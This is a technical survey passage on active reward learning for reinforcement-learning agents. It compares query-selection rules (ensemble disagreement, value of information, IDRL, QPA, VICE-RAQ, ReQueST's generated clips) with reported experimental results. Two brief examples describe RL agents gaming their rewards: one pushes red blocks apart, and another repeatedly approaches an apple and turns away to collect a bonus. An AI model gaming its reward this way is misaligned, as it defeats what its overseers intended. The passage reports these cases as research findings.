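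The quality of the uncertainty estimate matters in some settings. With advantage-weighted regression, disagreement computed from an ensemble beat random selection on 14 of the 16 recordings, while disagreement computed from dropout beat random selection on only four. However, the ensemble version also trained its policy on the predictions of seven networks instead of one, so part of its advantage may come from better predictions. Shin and colleagues' disagreement score is also coarse, because it only counts which clip each network ranks higher. They tried ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 networks and found the best return with 7, but this was on the hopping-robot recording where a constant reward beats all three.

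Wrong answers can do more harm than any selection rule is likely to make up for. In the 2024 REED experiments, PEBBLE on Quadruped had a normalised return of 0.94 with 2,000 correct answers, but 0.55 when a tenth of the answers were wrong. With only 250 correct answers it reached 0.53. The harm was smaller on a two-legged walking robot, where 1,000 answers with mistakes worked about as well as 500 without. All these runs selected queries by disagreement, so they don't show whether random selection would have suffered less. It might have, because a wrong answer does the most harm where the networks disagree and the answer decides between them. People probably also make more mistakes on pairs that look alike, which simulated teachers with a fixed error rate leave out.

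Chance alone could produce many of the differences on single tasks. In the REED experiments, PEBBLE's normalised return on Quadruped with 500 answers had a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs. With that spread, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.21 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.17, and with ten runs each it is still 0.09. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, would take about 70 runs per selection rule.

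Ensemble disagreement's 14 wins out of 16 are harder to explain by chance. If it were no better than random selection, it would win at least 14 only about 0.2% of the time, and the best of four such rules would do so somewhat under 1% of the time. So its advantage with that training algorithm is probably real, but the results with conservative Q-learning cast doubt on whether it is general. The evidence for images is much weaker, because only the Atari test, of those described here, compared disagreement with random selection when learning from pixels, and it ran each version three times.

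## Choosing queries by their effect on what the agent does

In the goal-and-wall example, one wrong prediction among 100 images cost the agent its whole return, while an error of 5 on every image cost it nothing. This suggests choosing queries by how the answers would change the agent's behaviour. The argument goes as follows:

1. The person answers questions so that the agent will act well. An accurate reward model is only a means to that.
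2. Many observations have no bearing on which policy is best. Some occur whatever the agent does, as Krueger and colleagues illustrate with the starting board in chess. Others lie where no sensible policy goes.
3. A label for such an observation can still lower the reward model's average error.
4. So a rule that aims at low average error will spend part of the budget on labels that do not improve the agent.

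Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a case in which the observation matters but further questions don't change what the agent does. Once the agent knows that one action is worse than another, learning exactly how much worse improves the reward model without changing the policy.

The argument's weak point is its second premise, because training a neural network on one label also changes its predictions for other images. Labelling a picture of a mug in a corner that the robot never visits may still help the network recognise upright mugs elsewhere. The argument therefore supports choosing queries by their total effect on behaviour, including this indirect effect, but not ignoring every image off the agent's path.

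### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard measure of this effect, the value of information. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it for a program that recommends items to a user. For an agent choosing a policy π, the same definition reads

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) max_π E[J(π) | y] − max_π E[J(π)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y to query q, and J(π) is the true return. The last term is the return the agent can expect if it acts on its current beliefs. The first is what it can expect if it hears the answer and then picks the best policy.

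Suppose the left route is worth 5, and the right route is worth either 0 or 8 with equal probability. If the agent doesn't ask, it goes left and gets 5. If it asks about the right route first, it gets 8 half the time and 5 otherwise, or 6.5 on average, so the question is worth 1.5. Now suppose both routes begin in a hallway whose reward is either −100 or +100. The hallway's reward is by far the largest uncertainty in the problem, but asking about it is worth nothing, as with Krueger and colleagues' corridor.

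Since the value of information has the same units as the return, the agent can weigh it against a penalty for bothering the person, and stop asking when no question is worth its penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes this comparison for assistants that can ask first or act immediately. It includes the chance that the user will correct a mistake when estimating the value of acting, since a correction also provides information. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) scores a question about which of two actions the person prefers by how much the answer should raise the value of the best action in the current state.

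Shin and colleagues use the name more loosely, applying it to disagreement and expected information gain, neither of which takes the agent's behaviour into account.

### Why nobody computes it exactly for images

The formula requires finding the best policy after every possible answer. With a deep network, this means refitting the reward model and training an agent each time. For 10,000 candidate pairs with two possible answers each, that is 20,000 training runs. Christiano and colleagues paid $25 for computing per Atari run, and at that price choosing a single question would cost $500,000. The formula also needs a probability distribution over reward functions, which a network provides only approximately.

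Even this would give the value of only one answer, whereas in practice more questions follow. Krueger and colleagues show that the full problem is hard even without images. Their agent chooses among K slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and pays a fee each time it chooses to see the result. An exact solution over n rounds must consider on the order of n^(2K) states of knowledge, or about 10⁴⁸ for six machines and 10,000 rounds.

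Looking only one answer ahead takes much less computation, but it often assigns a query a value of zero. Suppose the agent knows that machine A pays 60% of the time, and it has seen machine B pay 10 times out of 20. One more success would raise B's estimate to 11/21, or 52%, and the agent would still choose A. It would take six successes in a row for the agent to switch to B. A program that looks one answer ahead therefore stops asking, even though a series of answers could be well worth requesting.

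Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the number of answers m that could change the agent's choice, and to keep asking while

c × m < α × (expected regret from stopping now),

where c is the fee and α is an adjustable constant. In their tests this never quite beat the other methods at any one fee, but it was more robust when the fee changed. For problems with many states, they also suggest valuing a reward label by comparing an agent that knows every reward with one that knows every reward except this one. This avoids the zero, because the other missing answers no longer stand in the way.

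### Replanning for each possible answer

The calculation becomes practical if refitting and planning both take little computation. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, consider an underwater robot looking for scenes that interest a scientist. The acoustic link to the surface is so slow that the robot can send only a few of its images, one at a time, and the scientist marks each as interesting or not.

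The reward model is a logistic regression on a short description of each image, and the planner compares 50 possible paths. For every unlabelled image, the program pretends to receive a yes, refits the model and replans, then does the same for a no. The score is

p [R₁(τ₁) − R₁(τ)] + (1 − p) [R₀(τ₀) − R₀(τ)],

where p is the predicted probability of a yes, and τ is the path the robot currently plans to take. R₁ and R₀ are the predicted rewards after a yes and after a no, and τ₁ and τ₀ are the best paths under them. If the new predictions average out to the current ones, as they would for exact Bayesian beliefs, this is the value of information for one answer.

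For instance, a robot might expect a reward of 10 from its current path and 9 from another. An image has a 30% chance of being labeled interesting, which would raise the predicted reward for the other path to 14. The robot would then switch paths and gain 4. If the image were labeled not interesting, the robot would stay on its current path and gain nothing, so the image scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. An image whose label would change both paths' predicted rewards equally scores zero, however uncertain the label is.

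Jamieson and colleagues compared this rule with random selection, sending every nth image, and information gain. They also describe selection by entropy but left it out of the comparison. Across 69,120 simulated missions, the rule matched or beat the others at every link speed and collected up to 17% more reward than the next best. Its advantage was small when the link was fast enough for nearly every image to be labeled, or so slow that the robot learned almost nothing. Information gain produced a more accurate reward model than the rule did, but the robot collected less reward, as the argument implies.

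These experiments are only partly a test on images, because the simulated robot received the proportions of different kinds of terrain and life at each spot, not pixels. One set of maps was artificial, and the other came from a photograph of a coral reef. A system that has to retrain a deep network after each imagined answer could not use the rule in this form.

### Separating the returns of candidate policies

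Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) avoids imagining a new policy for each answer. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a small set of policies that could each turn out to be the best, and ask the question that best separates their returns. One cycle works like this:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current beliefs and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
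2. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return, D = G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
3. Among all possible queries, choose the one whose answer gives the most information about D.
4. Update the beliefs with the answer and repeat.

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing queries by how much they reveal about which policy is best. They rejected this because tracking a probability for every policy is infeasible, and because knowing which policy is best hardly matters when several have nearly the same return. The criterion they chose gives such policies little weight because the difference in return is small.

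If the beliefs are Gaussian, the second step picks the pair with the largest variance of D, and the third picks the query that leaves that variance smallest. The paper's example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Two routes could be best. One collects a cherry and an apple, the other collects a cherry and some corn, and neither collects a pear. Suppose the variances of the robot's beliefs about the ratings are 9 for the cherry, 9 for the pear, 1 for the apple and 4 for the corn. The cherry's rating cancels out, so D is the apple's rating minus the corn's, with variance 1 + 4 = 5.

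| Question about | Variance of the rating | Variance of D left after an exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry | 9 | 5 |
| Pear | 9 | 5 |
| Apple | 1 | 4 |
| Corn | 4 | 1 |

If the most uncertain rating is queried first, the first query is about the cherry or the pear and provides no useful information. IDRL selects the corn and then the apple, and needs two queries instead of four.

The table assumes that the ratings are independent. If the person's ratings of pears and corn had a correlation of 0.9, an answer about the pear would leave a variance of only 1.76. Asking about the pear would then be better than asking about the apple, even though neither route collects the pear. So the criterion can favor a query about an image off the agent's path when the answer gives information about images on it. When the inputs are pixels, however, those correlations come from the network's features,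 which may be wrong.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues train a network on comparisons and treat only its last layer as uncertain. They keep three candidate policies and, after each answer, continue training them instead of starting from scratch.

In the clearest test, a simulated swimmer or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each reward model learned from 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret of the resulting policies (lower is better).

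| Selection rule | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Information gain did slightly worse than random selection. It selected queries along the whole corridor, while IDRL began with queries near the start, where the early policies spent their time, and selected queries farther along as the policies improved. The reward function that IDRL learned was not necessarily more accurate overall.

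The corridor is close to an ideal case for IDRL, and the other results are less impressive. In a driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. On eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks, including a running robot. Each run took about 80 hours instead of 20 because IDRL trained three extra policies. None of the tests used images. IDRL also has a risk similar to that of ensembles. If every candidate policy makes the same mistake, the difference between their returns may not depend on the image that would expose it.

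Bajgar and colleagues apply a related idea to demonstrations, where each query is a starting position from which an expert shows what to do. For every state and alternative action, their program tracks whether the agent's own choice is right, nearly right or wrong, and it picks the demonstration expected to give the most information about this. They also show how a simpler, earlier method can get stuck. That method picks starting positions where the expert's next action is hardest to predict. In a grid world with a "jail" that the agent can't leave, every action in the jail is equally good, so the expert chooses at random and the method can keep picking the jail forever. These tests also used grid worlds rather than images.

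### Asking about what the agent does now

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the weak results of choosing queries by disagreement. The candidate pool usually contains a long history of behaviour, and the pairs with the most disagreement often show things the agent no longer does, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. An answer about such a pair may improve the reward model but does little to guide the current policy.

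Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) draws its queries from a smaller pool of recent episodes. In most tasks it keeps only the last 10 episodes instead of 100, and it picks pairs of clips from them at random, without an ensemble or an acquisition function. QPA also takes half of the agent's training data from these recent episodes. It cuts each answered pair of clips into 20 pairs of shorter clips and gives each the same answer as the original pair.

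The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, which selected queries by disagreement, and with an agent trained on the true reward. Each number is an average of five runs, and the last row gives a success rate in per cent.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
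| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80 | 84 | 100 |

QPA had the higher average in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues list, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain. The gain for the walking robot is over four times its standard error, but the gain on Quadruped is smaller than its standard error of about 190. Part of the improvement comes from the other two changes, but adding only the new selection rule to PEBBLE still improved its learning considerably on the three tasks Hu and colleagues tried. All inputs were body measurements, so these experiments don't test the method on images.

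Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. If the predicted reward is off by ε on average over what the current policy visits, and the agent's own estimates of future return add an error of α, then its estimate of the policy's value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ) + α. The predicted reward doesn't have to be accurate anywhere else. But the bound only covers the current policy's value. To improve, the agent must compare that policy with others, some of which go to places where the bound doesn't apply.

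Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar view in chemistry and engineering, where the labels come from slow calculations instead of people. An agent that redesigns molecules soon moves beyond those covered by the first labels, so the reward model needs to be accurate for the states the agent is visiting now. Eberhard and colleagues therefore regularly label a few of the states it has just visited. Their inputs were descriptions of molecules and airflow settings rather than images.

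### Checking whether apparent successes are real

Singh and colleagues did test their rule, VICE-RAQ, on camera images. Of the images seen since its last question, the robot asks about the one its classifier rates most likely to show success. They first tried asking about the images with the highest entropy, but this did not work well. If the classifier gives one image a success probability of 0.5 and another 0.95, a robot choosing by entropy asks about the first. But the agent heads for the second, so an error there does more damage. In the goal-and-wall example, a robot using VICE-RAQ would ask about the wall immediately.

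The rule costs almost nothing, because the program has already computed the probabilities. Its blind spot is a real success that the classifier rates as a failure. Singh and colleagues accept this as the less harmful kind of error. (A method that generates images with high predicted rewards, described later, looks for false positives before the agent reaches them.)

VICE-RAQ achieved the perfect scores mentioned earlier, using 25 questions on the mug task and 50 on the cloth task. On a third task for the real robot, putting a book into one of several gaps on a shelf, it succeeded in all ten trials with 75 questions and in 60% of trials without any. A simpler version, RAQ, used questions but did not treat all the images the agent collected as failures. It succeeded in 60% of trials with the mug, 100% with the cloth and none with the book. A classifier trained once at the start failed in every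 trial.

The results show that a few dozen answers can be enough to learn from pixels, but they are weaker evidence for this way of choosing the questions, because the robot experiments did not compare it with random selection. VICE-RAQ also counts every image the agent collects as a failure already, so only a "yes" gives it a new example. The questions therefore help by finding real successes, and VICE-RAQ corrects false positives largely without the person's help. The original reasoning applies more directly to RAQ, which learns from both answers.

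### Which labels turn out to matter

All these rules select queries by predicting which labels will be useful. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) measure usefulness after the labels are revealed. They start from recorded behaviour without rewards, reveal the true reward in a limited number of states, set the rest to zero and train a policy. They don't use a reward model to generalise from one state to another, so the choice of states matters more than it would with a learned reward network.

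Trying every set of labels is possible only in tiny problems. Choosing 25 of 50 states allows about 10¹⁴ sets, which would take over 100,000 years to test at 2,000 a minute. A faster method adds one state at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the trained policy's return. It needs at most 1,250 tests and came close to the best possible result. However, someone must report the true return of every trial policy, so the method is more a research tool than a way to save a person's time.

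Chaudhari and colleagues also compared rules that need no such reports. The table shows average returns in three of their environments and, in brackets, the share of states that were labelled. The "Guided" rule starts with frequently visited states and gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable state found so far.

| Environment | Common in the recording | Common under the current policy | Guided | Uniformly random |
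| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree (10%) | 6.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Cliff walk (30%) | −463 | −93 | −370 | −1,275 |
| Two rooms (50%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Selecting queries by following the current policy, roughly as QPA does, worked best by far on the cliff and worst in the tree. In the two rooms, random selection did best by a wide margin. The agent there has to pass through a bottleneck that rarely appears in the recording, so a rule based on frequent visits tends to miss it.

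The best sets of labels contained states along the best path and, where actions had uncertain results, nearby states from which the agent could return to it. Even at small budgets, they also included traps and other penalty states. An agent with a good policy never enters a trap, but it needs the trap's label to learn to avoid it, so a rule that selects only states a good agent visits would miss these labels. The experiments covered six small environments and four simplified Atari games, and none used camera images.

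### When earlier teaching was misleading

The rules so far depend on what the agent believes before it asks, and earlier teaching can make those beliefs wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee, taking care to avoid a laptop but paying little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot may become somewhat confident that distance to people hardly matters. If it chooses queries by information gain, it then treats this as nearly settled and wastes early questions correcting the mistake.

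*Asking Smarter Questions* builds on an earlier method by the same researchers, which sorts features into those the person taught well, those the demonstrations left unclear, and those that are irrelevant to the task. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, forgets what it learned about the unclear ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. It still chooses questions by ordinary information gain, but nearly all the uncertainty is now in the unclear features, so the questions are about those.

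Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest. Across 20 simulated cases, their method beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case where the demonstrations had left two features unclear.

They also tried adding explanations that told people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, the rewritten beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The robot was given the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the sorting is wrong. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, performance with explanations rose at first and then fell, because the answers no longer showed how that feature traded off against the others. The robot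 also started with a list of features, such as distances and angles. With images, someone would first have to train a network to recognise them.

### When the policy or the environment changes

A reward model fitted to the current policy's behaviour may be wrong outside that behaviour. Training can then push the policy into states where the model's predictions are unreliable, and another agent, or the same agent in another kitchen, may start in such states. New policies failed in this way in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

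Methods usually handle changes in the policy by continuing to query during training. When the agent reaches new states, its recent behaviour enters the query pool, and the next answers correct the reward predictions there. Hu and colleagues also tested whether to include some queries about older behaviour as a precaution. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole history made their agents perform worse on the walking and running tasks. They attribute this to such queries finding valuable states only by luck.

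This reply holds only while someone is still answering queries. On some of the harder tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, QPA at first learned faster than an agent with the true reward, then stopped improving once the queries ended. Hu and colleagues think the learned reward suits the current policy especially well, for example by penalising detours more strictly than the true reward does. That would explain the fast start, but it is also a reason to doubt that the learned reward would suit a different policy. The test of older queries provides little evidence about transfer, because every agent in it continued in the environment where it had learned.

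IDRL is somewhat less exposed because it compares several policies, which may visit different states. Still, Lindner and colleagues concede that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and they suggest choosing queries for a range of environments instead of one. Bajgar and colleagues' criterion covers the agent's choice in every state, which should protect against a new starting position. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the best sets of labels for one recording also worked on recordings made by other policies. Neither the criterion nor this finding covers a change in the environment itself.

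The choice of query rule therefore depends on how the reward model will be used after the last answer. Jamieson and colleagues recommend their behaviour-based rule for a robot that is learning during a mission, and information gain for training a reward model beforehand. A person who plans to reuse the model for other agents or in other rooms has good reason to accept some answers that do not improve the current policy.

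## Asking about generated images and clips

Every rule so far chooses among images that the agent or a person has already recorded. If none of them shows a certain danger, the agent cannot ask about it, and it can add such an image to the pool only by encountering the danger. This does no harm in a video game. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a standard reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning to drive in Car Racing, but a real car could not learn this way.

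The pool can also lack an image because of where the agent starts. Suppose an agent practises in one corner of a square, close to its goal, while a trap lies near the opposite corner. The agent reaches the goal without going near the trap, so the pool contains no image of the trap for disagreement or coverage to select. If the agent later starts in the opposite corner, it may walk into the trap.

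ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), generates the clips it asks about. (The name stands for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization.)

### How ReQueST builds a query

For Car Racing, the method works like this:

1. An agent drives at random and the program records the images and actions. Nobody answers questions at this stage.
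2. The program trains an encoder that compresses each image from 12,288 pixel values to 32 numbers, called the latent state, and a decoder that turns latent states back into images.
3. It trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
4. It searches for a clip that scores highly on some objective. The search starts from an arbitrary clip, computes how a small change to each latent state or action would change the score, adjusts them all, and repeats.
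5. The decoder turns the result into images, and the person labels each step as good (the car reaches new road), neutral (it is on road already covered) or unsafe (it is off the road).
6. The program refits an ensemble of four classifiers to all the labels and returns to step 4.

The predicted reward is the average of three fixed rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the labels. In Car Racing, the fixed rewards are 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe, so a step with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 7 − 0.1 = 6.9. In a navigation task with a trap, Reddy and colleagues used 1, 0 and −10, and the same probabilities would give −0.3.

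Once the person is satisfied, the agent uses both models to plan. It tries out sequences of actions in the dynamics model, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

### The four objectives

In each round, ReQueST generates one clip for each of four objectives.

- Disagreement: at each step, the program measures how far each classifier's probabilities are from the ensemble's average, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The mean of these divergences equals the expected information gain from the earlier formula, with three possible answers instead of two.
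- Highest predicted reward: if the model wrongly scores some image as good, this search tends to find it. In the goal-and-wall example it could find the wall before the agent had ever seen it, whereas VICE-RAQ has to wait until the robot gets there.
- Lowest predicted reward: this produces extra examples of unsafe behaviour, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- Novelty: the program compares the clip's latent states with all labelled ones. A pair at distance d contributes −exp(−d), so an exact copy contributes −1 and a pair at distance 3 only −0.05. The search therefore moves away from labelled images but gains little by going ever farther.

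The navigation task shows how these queries work together. The first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right through neutral positions to good ones at the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions farther in that direction would be even better, so the first clips with the highest predicted reward lay in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. Later, the queries for the highest reward were concentrated inside the goal, those for the lowest reward inside the trap, and those for disagreement along the edges of both.

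Which objective helped most depended on the task. When Reddy and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time, removing disagreement hurt performance most in navigation, while removing the objective of minimising predicted reward hurt most in Car Racing. In handwritten digit recognition, novelty helped at first, but the images it produced became repetitive, and with enough labels ReQueST did better without it.

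### Realism against information

A search that is free to choose any latent states can produce images that look like nothing in the environment. ReQueST therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where τ is the clip, J is the objective, p(τ) is the probability of the clip under the learned models, and λ sets the weight of realism.

Suppose one clip has J = 0.30 and log p = −20, and a more ordinary one has J = 0.20 and log p = −5. With λ = 0, the first scores higher. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 0.10 and 0.15, so the second scores higher. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the extreme case, where the search can choose only the actions and, in principle, the starting state, and the dynamics model computes everything that follows.

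The best setting differed between their three tests:

| Test | Training conditions | Final test | What the generator could produce | Best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | All ten digits | Intermediate |
| 2D navigation | Start far from the trap | Start near the trap | Any position | 0 |
| Car Racing | Ordinary driving | The same | Clips learned from recorded driving | ∞ |

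Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail. Car Racing is the only one of the three tests that involves both images and a sequence of decisions, and the most realistic setting worked best there. This was partly because the agent saw the same kinds of scenes in training and in the final test, which made stranger scenes less useful, and partly because strange images are hard to label. For intermediate values of λ, even high ones, the clips were at first incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real image and restrict how the scene could change.

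The user in these tests was a program, so human confusion cannot explain the result. But according to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user for Car Racing was a model trained on expert and random driving. It probably gave unreliable labels for images unlike those it was trained on, much as a person would for unfamiliar images.

### What the simulated tests found

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with three other ways of getting clips, running each test with three random seeds. Two used real behaviour in the training environment, one from a policy that maximised the current reward model and the other from random actions. The third drew random samples from ReQueST's generator.

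ReQueST did at least twice as well as the methods that used real behaviour. In navigation, its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real behaviour entered it 75% of the time and never completed the task. ReQueST also lowered the false positive rate in navigation.

This is strong evidence that generated queries can fill a gap in the pool, but the first two tests were easy. The digit generator had trained on all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment. In navigation, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, and a query could show any position. A generator that learned from the same limited experience as the agent would have had much more trouble producing a trap. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, where nothing was missing, ReQueST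 did no better than using real behaviour and sometimes did worse.

On Car Racing, ReQueST won without any such help. The clips of real behaviour were too similar and seldom showed the car off the road.

Comparing against random samples isolates the gain from choosing queries, since both methods could use the same generator. Optimised queries did clearly better in Car Racing, and mainly made learning faster with the digits and in navigation. Selection therefore mattered on images, even at the most realistic setting, although there were only three seeds and a program supplied the labels.

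### Real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. It had to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid two red blocks.

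Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, 160 hours in total, with instructions to go everywhere but stay safe. Their 15,000 recorded runs trained the dynamics model, which took eight graphics processors about two weeks. The reward model needed far less of people's time:

1. The dynamics model produced 500 clips from random actions, each 50 frames long. A contractor spent eight hours sketching a reward curve for each, high near an apple and at the minimum near the edge or a block.
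2. The program trained a first reward model on the sketches and used it to generate 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest. A contractor sketched these in two hours, and the program retrained the model.

In the arena with the edge, the agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent barely learned the task. The distance between the blocks determined its reward, so it learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples.

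These results show that people can teach a reward through generated video, but not that the choice of clips matters. Rahtz and colleagues optimised clips only for the highest and lowest predicted reward, not for disagreement or novelty, and they never trained a reward model on 700 random clips for comparison. They trained some reward models on fewer sketches, but drew these from the random and optimised clips together. Performance levelled off at about 250 sketches, so beyond that the number of sketches was probably not the main limit.

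The learned reward was only partly responsible for the remaining failures. Because the sketches assigned higher reward to being closer to an apple, the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus for when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The optimised clips were unlikely to reveal this behaviour because they were generated to maximise the predicted reward without the bonus.

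### Letting a person drive inside the model

Generating an optimised clip also takes time. Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated ReQueST on Car Racing with a real person giving the labels, and each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate. Their best ReQueST model used 75 clips. The person spent about 102 minutes labelling and another four hours waiting for the computer.

As an alternative, the person played the game inside the learned simulator. The decoder showed the current latent state as an image, the person pressed an arrow key, and the dynamics model predicted what came next. Ten episodes took five minutes, and the person deliberately drove onto the grass in some of them. The program then took clips from these episodes for labelling.

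With the same kinds of label, the driven clips gave a higher return than ReQueST's at every budget tested. They were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4. Time on the grass did not clearly differ. The evidence for the higher return is fairly weak (p = 0.06). It comes from ten test drives by the best model of each type, so it doesn't account for luck in training.

A person who drives is also selecting queries. Someone who already knows that grass is bad can produce an example in seconds, while ReQueST has to search for one with a reward model that may not yet recognise grass. Choosing among episodes that had already been driven seemed to matter little. When the person compared pairs of clips instead of labelling single steps, Kazantzidis and colleagues drew the pairs at random, because other selection rules had offered no significant advantage in early trials. This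 fits the earlier argument that selection helps little when most candidates in the pool are useful.

The approach requires a person who can operate the agent and knows the dangers. It would not have found the false reward in the far corner of the navigation task unless the person had happened to steer the agent there.

### Can people judge images that are not real?

People can often judge generated clips, but they also skip many of them. In the driving experiments, two people went through the same 600 pairs of generated clips, and both skipped 172 of them, or 29%, because the images contained errors or the choice was unclear. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on only 2% of the pairs in which a car left the road, but on 23% of the pairs in which both cars stayed on it. People seem to recognise danger in generated video quite reliably, even when they disagree about which driving is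 better.

In the 3D arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes degraded into patches of colour. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to sketch a reward of zero whenever the image was too blurred to judge. This is sensible, but zero is well above the penalty for the edge, so if the generator tends to blur the view near the edge, the reward model may learn that such views are harmless.

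### When the dynamics model is wrong

A more serious objection is that a dynamics model trained on safe behaviour has little data on the dangerous situations ReQueST needs it to predict. The search can make this worse because it looks for extreme predicted rewards, which can come from errors in the dynamics model as easily as from errors in the reward model. When the dynamics model is at fault, the person may be correcting a prediction about something that could never happen.

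Rahtz and colleagues tested part of this objection. They deleted every recorded run in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had marked views close to the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to keep away from it even though the model's training data contained no falls.

This works only if images can show where a safe situation becomes dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises.

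The dynamics model doesn't have to be very accurate everywhere. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one on 25 recorded episodes of Car Racing instead of 600. It could barely reproduce turns, but an agent that learned from comparisons of its clips still drove reasonably well. When the model was trained on only ten episodes, the agent could hardly drive.

Collecting data for the dynamics model takes the most human time. In the 3D arena, exploration took 160 of the 170 hours that people worked. If the same model were reused for n tasks, each with its own reward function, each task would need about 160/n + 10 hours, which is 170 hours for one task and 26 hours each for ten. This assumes that the first exploration covered everything the later tasks need.

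### Planning in imagination, asking about real clips

Later methods combine dynamics models with comparisons. MoP-RL, from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023), takes its candidate clips from its planner. At each step, the planner draws many sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the best, and draws new ones near them for the next round. MoP-RL saves some of the predicted clips from every round, including rejected ones, because those from the last round look too similar to compare. It then asks about the pairs with the highest expected information gain.

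In a maze seen as images, MoP-RL reached the goal in 4 of 16 attempts with 1,000 simulated answers, and in 11 of 16 when it also started from ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never reached the goal, even with more experience of the maze. However, Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images themselves, and they did not compare choosing pairs by information gain with choosing them at random. The result supports learning a dynamics model more than it supports the rule for choosing queries.

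UBP2, short for Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, uses imagined clips only to decide what the agent should do next. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, score each imagined plan by

Σ γᵗ (r + a σ_r + b σ_d) + γᴴ (q + c σ_q).

Here r is the predicted reward at step t, q is the estimated return after the plan ends at step H, and the σ terms measure the uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that later return. The program tunes the weights a, b and c during training. The agent acts on the plan with the highest score, which leads it toward promising behaviour whose outcome is still uncertain. The questions then compare clips of what the agent actually did.

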